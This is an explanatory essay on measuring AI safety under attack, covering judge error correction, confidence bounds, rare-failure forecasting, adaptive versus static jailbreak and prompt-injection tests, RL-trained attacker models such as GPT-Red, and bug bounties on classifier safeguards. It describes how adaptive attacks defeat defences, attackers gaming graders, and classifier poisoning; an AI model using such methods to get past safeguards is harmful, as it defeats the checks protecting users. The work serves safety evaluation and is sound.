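With real judges, too, the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which an attack had a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

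False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe system will appear to have an attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts per goal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports evidence of this effect from 6,642 hand-graded replies by four openly available models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, an attack that relies on a very large number of attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The judges' accuracy also varied with the model under attack. When the prompts were unaltered, one widely used judge correctly graded 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, on samples where guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they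 sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

The title overstates the finding somewhat. People graded only the replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most replies and are easy to classify. The judges would be more accurate across everything a model writes. But the flagged replies determine an attack success rate, so the finding is still serious for anyone who reports one without checking the successes by hand.

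### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges and shows how to calculate a margin of error.

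The correction needs a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have graded. The set must include both real successes and failures, or the tester can't estimate both error rates. The judge must also do better than chance, meaning it flags a larger share of real successes than of failures. If the two shares are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if they are close, small errors in estimating them produce large errors in the result.

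Calibration takes a lot of human work. Suppose the testers of systems A and B hand-grade 100 successes and 100 failures from each system. Each corrected rate would still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points by the formula that Lee and colleagues use, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number of other replies.

Calibrating the judge on one system and reusing the result for others saves money, but it can make comparisons less accurate. If the testers corrected system B's score with system A's error rates, they would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which would widen the false gap between two equally safe systems from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure with judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate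 by 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. A shared correction in that subject ranked the models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Jailbreak replies probably vary even more in style than exam answers, so the risk there may be greater.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's performance separately for each system and each jailbreak method. The judge's error rates also change with the number of attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of individual replies will wrongly flag 92% of unachieved goals after 50 attempts, so a tester who uses single-reply error rates to correct an attack success rate for 50 attempts will get the wrong answer.

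Some developers need to show only that a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the score the judge would give a system exactly at the limit, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 5% and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. A system exactly at the limit would score 14%. If the developer has estimated the error rates from 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, all graded by hand, and the judge grades 10,000 replies, the formula lowers the passing score to about 9%. But a system that resisted every attack would still score about 10% from false positives, so it would usually be rejected. With 1,000 hand-graded failed attacks instead of 100, the passing score would rise to about 12%, and a very safe system could pass.

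### What zero successes can support

Developers sometimes report that no attack in a test succeeded. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent random trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a drug harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

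Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, accepts the criticisms of Chouldechova and colleagues but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one popular test set, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. It is also good evidence that a system fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, because it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. When the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, so a clean result on a test of this size is very weak evidence about rare and catastrophic failures.

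Comparing two systems' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per system, the chance is 23%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and a tester would need more if some were variants of the same seed.

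The bound covers only prompts drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a test that finds no failures places no limit on failures in real use, since every failure could come from a type of prompt that is rare in the test but common outside it.

A failure rate measured on random prompts doesn't predict how often an attacker who searches for failures will succeed. Suppose that one possible prompt in a million defeats a system. A test of 300 random prompts will almost certainly miss these prompts, but an attacker can study each refusal, keep the changes that seem to help and find a working prompt after a few hundred attempts. Even an attacker who learns nothing from refusals may succeed. If none of the 300 test prompts defeats the system, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, and a rate just under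 that bound gives the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

Counting each of a skilled attacker's attempts as a trial doesn't fix this either. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has completed one trial. To get more trials, other people would have to repeat the whole campaign without sharing what they learned. If ten such campaigns all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next would succeed would be about 26%.

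A failed campaign is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weaker system. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Its failure multiplies the odds of the system being safe by nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Developers can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by running the same campaign against a model known to be vulnerable, but Kaur finds that they almost never report the result.

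### Forecasting rare failures

A test may include a few thousand prompts, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that larger scale from a test that produced none. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a small, measurable chance of producing a harmful reply, and they base their predictions on this chance.

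They first estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour for every prompt in the test, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer. They keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores will follow a straight line:

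$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the line to the ten prompts. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in 100,000, and reversing the conversion turns that score into a probability.

Jones and colleagues tried this with automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the misuse forecasts were that close 86% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a true probability of 1% could be forecast as anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a method that fitted a standard bell curve to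 all the scores did worse.

A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

Many small risks can also add up. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful reply across all queries as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance that query $i$ produces one. This extends the formula for repeated attempts to prompts with different probabilities. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

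Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute but misses equally harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. All the experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and none included attackers who adapt to the model's replies, so the forecasts share the main weakness of the zero-success bound.

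*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) later applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, understating the risk. The researchers then trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and report little or no loss of safety or performance.

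Sampling is a slow way to measure tiny probabilities, since a reply that occurs once in a million attempts takes about a million attempts to see. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs far fewer samples, called importance sampling. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model is to write it. They then use the weighted replies to estimate the original's failure rate.

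### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces numbers for comparison. Much red teaming instead aims to prove that a failure exists, which takes only one confirmed example. For example, when GPT-4o answered a tester in an imitation of the tester's voice, OpenAI didn't need a success rate to know the model could do it.

When the goal is to find failures to fix, one successful attack is more useful than any number of failed ones. Kaur notes that a harmful reply that testers can reproduce shows that the system can produce it, whereas a test that finds no harmful replies can rarely show that the system is incapable of them. The developer can start fixing the failure without knowing how common it is. But finding one failure in each of two systems doesn't show which fails more often, because the testers may have searched one harder.

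## Experiments with fixed tests, adaptive attackers and AI-generated attacks

How hard testers search matters even more when they want to predict how a system will cope with attacks that nobody has tried yet. A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks that testers run unchanged against every model. Real attackers are often adaptive, meaning they change their attacks in response to the system. Experiments that compare static and adaptive tests suggest that a bad score on known attacks is a real warning, but that a good score is much weaker evidence of how the system will cope with attacks designed for it.

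### Early experiments and standard tests

In an early experiment at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 US crowdworkers to chat with AI models and get them to say harmful things. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. They compared a plain language model with three versions that had safeguards, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters:

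- One version had a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- Another wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful.
- The last used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that reinforces whatever earns a reward, to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, but size made little difference to the others. The version that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though it was often harmless only because it was evasive. The prompt made no significant difference, although it had seemed effective in Anthropic's earlier static tests. So even in 2022, a safeguard that did well on a fixed test could fail to help once people were able to respond to the model.

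Ganguli and colleagues measured success using workers' ratings of their own attacks, from 0 to 4, and the scoring model's ratings of the replies. The model's ratings may have overstated how well the two safeguards that relied on it worked. About 50 of the workers produced 80% of the attacks, but the main results held when the researchers accounted for this. They also released all 38,961 attacks, which other researchers could use to build classifiers and automated attackers. Developers now rely more on specialists and trained attacker models than on crowdworkers.

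*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a Google DeepMind project, replaced the crowdworkers with a language model that generated about 500,000 questions for a chatbot. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer to provoke offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but most of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept repeating a line of questioning that had worked. The project made testing far cheaper. It also showed that a high success rate can come from finding the same weakness repeatedly.

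By 2024, researchers had many automated attacks but no common way to compare them. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, supplied 510 harmful requests and used them to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. It also standardised details that earlier studies had not controlled, such as the length of the reply given to the judge, which could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percentage points. No attack worked on every model, and every defence failed against at least one attack. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

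StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), dealt with the problem of jailbreaks that get past a refusal but produce nothing useful. Its judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{2}$$

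A refusal scores 0 however well written it is, and a vague answer scores low even if the model complied. Many jailbreaks with high published success rates scored poorly on this measure. The researchers also found that jailbreaks that bypass a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

Researchers still use HarmBench's requests as goals, but they increasingly write new attacks for each system instead of reusing old ones. JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, accepts adaptive attacks and archives them so that others can reproduce the results (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). Some newer tests replace the success rate with other measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

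### Measuring the safety lost under attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a system does when someone attacks it. As MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains, testers first give the system a standard set of hazardous prompts and calculate a safety score. They then apply jailbreaks, such as role-playing and misdirection, and calculate the score again with the same judge. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

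$$\text{Resilience Gap} = S_{\text{baseline}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

The first version of the benchmark covered 39 text models. Their safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower grade. According to MLCommons, none did as well under attack as without it. Five systems that also accept images lost an average of 25.27 points.

MLCommons uses well-known public attacks, so developers could have trained their models to resist them. The large average drop is more worrying because many systems failed despite this opportunity. A small drop is weak evidence of safety, since it may reflect familiarity with the test.

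The difference between a system's safety scores with and without an attack can also mislead. Suppose the safety score is the share of safe replies. If system A falls from 98% to 80% under attack and system B falls from 70% to 60%, B has the smaller drop but gives twice as many unsafe replies under attack. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the difference. They also need a measure of over-refusal, as they do with attack success rates.

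MLCommons released these results as a draft and removed the systems' names from the grades in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. It planned a full version for early 2026 with a more accurate judge and more attacks, but continued to list the benchmark as a draft.

Many standard tests also consist of single messages, whereas an attacker can hold a conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested models both ways and found that attack success rates could differ greatly. The difference was 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco concludes that a model's resistance to single messages cannot be used as a measure of its resistance to longer attacks.

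### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the value of static tests. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, which is input that tries to override a model's higher-priority instructions. Attackers often hide this input in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

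The researchers adjusted existing attack methods to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. In one method, a language model wrote several candidate attacks and a program tried them on the defended system. A second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the program showed some of the best and most varied attempts to the first model, which wrote improved versions. This search could use up to 800 queries on each scenario. Another method used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model on its own successes and failures.

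Adaptive attacks defeated defences of every type:

- **Safety prompts.** RPO adds text to the prompt that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. The attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench goals.
- **Training on attacks.** The same kind of attacker had a success rate of 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and succeeded in every case it tried against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. MetaSecAlign, also a defence against prompt injection, had reported a rate of 2% on a static test, and the search method raised it to 96%.
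- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it and made the protected model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

For several defences against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack and the search method on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

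| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside content | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
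| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second run without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Measuring only attack success would have made PIGuard look much more impressive.

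The fixed attack did have some predictive value. Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations: four models, each with one of these seven defences or none. The search method succeeded in 69% of scenarios on average in the 12 combinations where the fixed attack never succeeded, and in 93% in the other 20. GPT-5 Mini accounts for eight of the 12, so much of the difference may come from that model.

Where the fixed attack had a 0% success rate, adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 89% of the time, so the zeros could not be used to estimate the real risk. For GPT-5 Mini, the static test had reached saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates systems because they all score at or near the maximum. The fixed attack's success rate was 0% with every defence and with no defence. Under the search method, the rate was 75% with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a large difference that the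 static test could not detect.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. The search method received a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider might not see. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. But where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests might stop some of these attackers, but the experiments didn't test that.

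The automated attacks still missed weaknesses that people found. More than 500 people competed to break some of the same defences. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search method attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because many people could try each scenario, while the search had only one run at each. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search.

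Adaptive attackers can also learn to exploit the judge that scores their attacks. In tests of StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing that the defence had failed. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such false successes. Without this check, a developer could underestimate a defence.

### Training on some attacks and testing on others

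Three of the 12 defences relied on training against known attacks, and all three failed. Other experiments are more encouraging. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on successful attacks from three automated methods. An automated system tried different training recipes and kept an update only if it improved safety, preserved the model's ability to follow instructions and limited over-refusal.

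The researchers then tested the models with X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several messages and that they had left out of training. Training on other attacks cut X-Teaming's average success rate from 86% to 31%. Against leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, it succeeded between 57% and 85% of the time.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports even better results with fixed attacks. A version of its defence trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% for a version also trained on two families of jailbreak. Both versions refused about 10% of the requests in a test of over-refusal.

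These findings can be consistent with those of Nasr and colleagues, because an attack can be new to a system without being designed for it. X-Teaming adjusts to a model's replies, but its inventors didn't rework it to exploit the behaviour that ReSI's training produces. Likewise, MetaSecAlign's developers could report a 2% attack success rate until other researchers set out to break that defence specifically. Testing on an unfamiliar attack is a good check for memorisation, but it doesn't show how the system would fare once attackers had studied it.

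Nasr and colleagues point to a decade of research on similar problems in image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks rarely helped for long. Generating new attacks throughout training, aimed at the model's current weaknesses, did produce meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Protection from a few examples

If developers cannot anticipate every attack, they might respond quickly to each new one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much protection a developer could gain from seeing only a few successful examples of an attack.

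The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. They tried five ways of responding to observed jailbreaks. In the best one, a language model wrote imitations of an observed jailbreak aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the imitations and a set of harmless requests. They tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on altered versions, such as ones that used a different code to disguise the request.

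After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered versions. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full number of imitations. A simpler response, in which a language model wrote rules to match patterns in the text, worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones.

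The altered versions still resembled attacks that the classifier had seen, so the experiment measured how far protection spreads from one example to similar attacks. It did not test a wholly new strategy, and no one tried to get around the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, but this result may be too favourable. The harmless requests used in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the classifier may have become unusually good at recognising that kind of request.

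In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the method with a newer classifier and three of the six strategies. They trained the classifier until it correctly classified at least 90% of validation examples for each strategy. When its training data hadn't been tampered with, it wrongly flagged 0.8% to 3.2% of harmless requests across four datasets, including two unrelated to WildChat. This supports the claim that the method can work without blocking many ordinary users, although it doesn't reproduce the original figures. They also found that attackers could corrupt the classifier by planting specially written examples among the jailbreaks it learns from.

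Even if the method works perfectly, someone has to succeed with a jailbreak before the developer can respond. Peng and colleagues assume the developer will notice the successful jailbreak afterwards. They consider the approach better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Training a model to attack

Developers can also produce new attacks themselves before release by training one model to attack another. It is hard to reward the attacking model for success without making it repeat itself, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did.

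*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a two-stage method for generating attacks. A language model first brainstormed specific goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and the researchers then trained a separate attacker model to pursue them. Part of the attacker's reward came from a moderation model that detects harmful replies, and part came from rules written for the particular goal. Without those rules, the attacker could have ignored difficult goals and earned rewards for whichever harmful reply was easiest to get. The attacker made several attempts in a row and earned more when a new attack differed in style from its earlier ones.

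OpenAI trained its current attacker, GPT-Red, mainly to find prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The training used self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or working through emails. The training program chooses a harmful goal and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the results until it is ready to submit a final version.

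GPT-Red gets no reward if automated checks find that it broke the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not control. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes its original task, so it can't get the reward by refusing to work. Training then updates both models.

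For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's reward depends on how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red gets no reward for attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the defender to translate or rephrase it, because the user would learn nothing new.

Much of the variety in GPT-Red's attacks comes from training against many defenders. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against nine defenders with different strengths learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that beat one defender often failed against the others. Wallace and colleagues also compared an attacker that revised its attacks after each reply with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised its attacks succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number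 of attempts. Extrapolating from independent attempts would therefore underestimate how often such an attacker succeeds.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios recreated from a public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better when it could practise on the target, so practice explains some of GPT-Red's lead. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

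GPT-Red also worked against a real AI agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI first had it practise on a simulation of the agent. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order.

### Why testers need a held-out attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model may resist GPT-Red without being much safer against other attackers. If GPT-Red's attacks often use certain phrasings or kinds of deception, GPT-5.6 could learn to recognise just those patterns. Testing whether its resistance is more general requires a held-out attacker, whose outputs the developer has not used in training.

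Wallace and colleagues held out several things, but mostly not the attacker. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They kept some datasets out of training, along with every task in which an agent writes software. They also let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 directly in the competition scenarios. For attacks from a different source, they used the ones that people had written for the original competition. The attack success rates look very different depending on the test:

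| Source of the attacks | Attacks fixed in advance | Attacker able to adapt to GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, which supplied training attacks | 11% to just under 50% | Below 4% |
| People, whose attacks were not used in training | 0% | Not reported |

GPT-Red's fixed attacks did better than GPT-Red did when it could adapt. The two figures don't measure the value of adapting, because the scenarios differed. The fixed sets also included attacks that OpenAI had selected for their strength, and kinds of task that weren't in GPT-5.6's robustness training.

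The 0% is the only figure in the table from a held-out source. (The judge recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the attack had failed.) However, people wrote those attacks to beat earlier models and could not revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted. The most informative result would come from a capable attacker that OpenAI had not used in training and that had time to study GPT-5.6 and change tactics, but that cell is empty. The held-out attacker in GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests doesn't provide this result, because its prompts were fixed too.

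OpenAI reports that the Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in a message to the model instead of in outside content. Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to one class of direct attack, which an attacker model had produced in an earlier training run, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Both results are good evidence that the training worked against the kinds of attack OpenAI had found, but they don't measure how often an attacker using other methods would succeed.

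GPT-Red's two success rates are also measured differently. Its 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack, while its rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, so dividing one by the other would not give the size of the improvement. GPT-5.6 is still clearly much more resistant, since Wallace and colleagues also found a steady fall in success rates across successive models when they measured them all in the same way.

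As with Kaur's red-teaming campaigns, a held-out attacker's failure is informative only if the attacker would probably have beaten a weaker system. Testers can check this by running the attacker against the older model too.

A held-out attacker also stops being an independent test once a developer trains a model on its successful attacks. Repeatedly using the attacker's scores to choose between versions of a model causes the same problem more slowly, because the chosen version will tend to be the one that happens to do well against that attacker. To measure each release fairly, developers therefore need a continuing supply of attackers they haven't trained against.

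## Public competitions and bounties as sources of safety data

Prizes can attract attackers whose work a developer has not used in training. In a competition, many people attack several models for a few weeks, while in a bug bounty, a company pays for reports of flaws in its own product. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that competitions are particularly useful for models that already resist known static attacks.

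Public competitions and bounties produce two kinds of safety data. One is the amount of effort, usually measured in hours or attempts, that people spent before they broke a safeguard. Participants could adapt their attacks to the system they were testing, but the resulting figure applies only to that system. The other is an archive of successful attacks, which testers can rerun on later models to compare them, although these fixed attacks don't adapt to each new model.

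### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on a new safeguard made up of an input classifier and an output classifier. The company had trained both on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a whole class of prohibited requests. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes answers to many questions.

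Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active participants. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unprotected model's answers usually contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

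None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so the result depended partly on which ten questions Anthropic had picked.

Many of the best reports fooled the grader rather than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this report. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but it should count in a test of the whole system, because a real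 attacker could have used the bug.

More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built an improved version, focused on chemical weapons, that cut the jailbreak success rate in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, although the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

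The bounty's participants spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the low refusal rate is for the improved version, which they never targeted. These results therefore don't show that a single safeguard both withstood the attacks and had a low refusal rate.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic later ran bounties on versions that were practical to deploy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. The first was the original design with a much lower refusal rate. The second replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The third saved money by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. The fourth also had two stages, but its first stage was a probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and reads the protected model's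 internal activity while the model writes.

This time there were eight questions, and Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers, relative to the original design |
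|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the original design answered all eight questions, after what participants reported as an average of 27 hours' work. Nobody had fully broken this design when it refused 44% of traffic, but participants did so once Anthropic had made it usable. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

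The final version uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. Its refusal rate is also low, and its over-refusal rate should be lower still, because some of the requests it refused were presumably harmful.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final version were as easy to break per attempt as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the original design's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. These figures treat attempts as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

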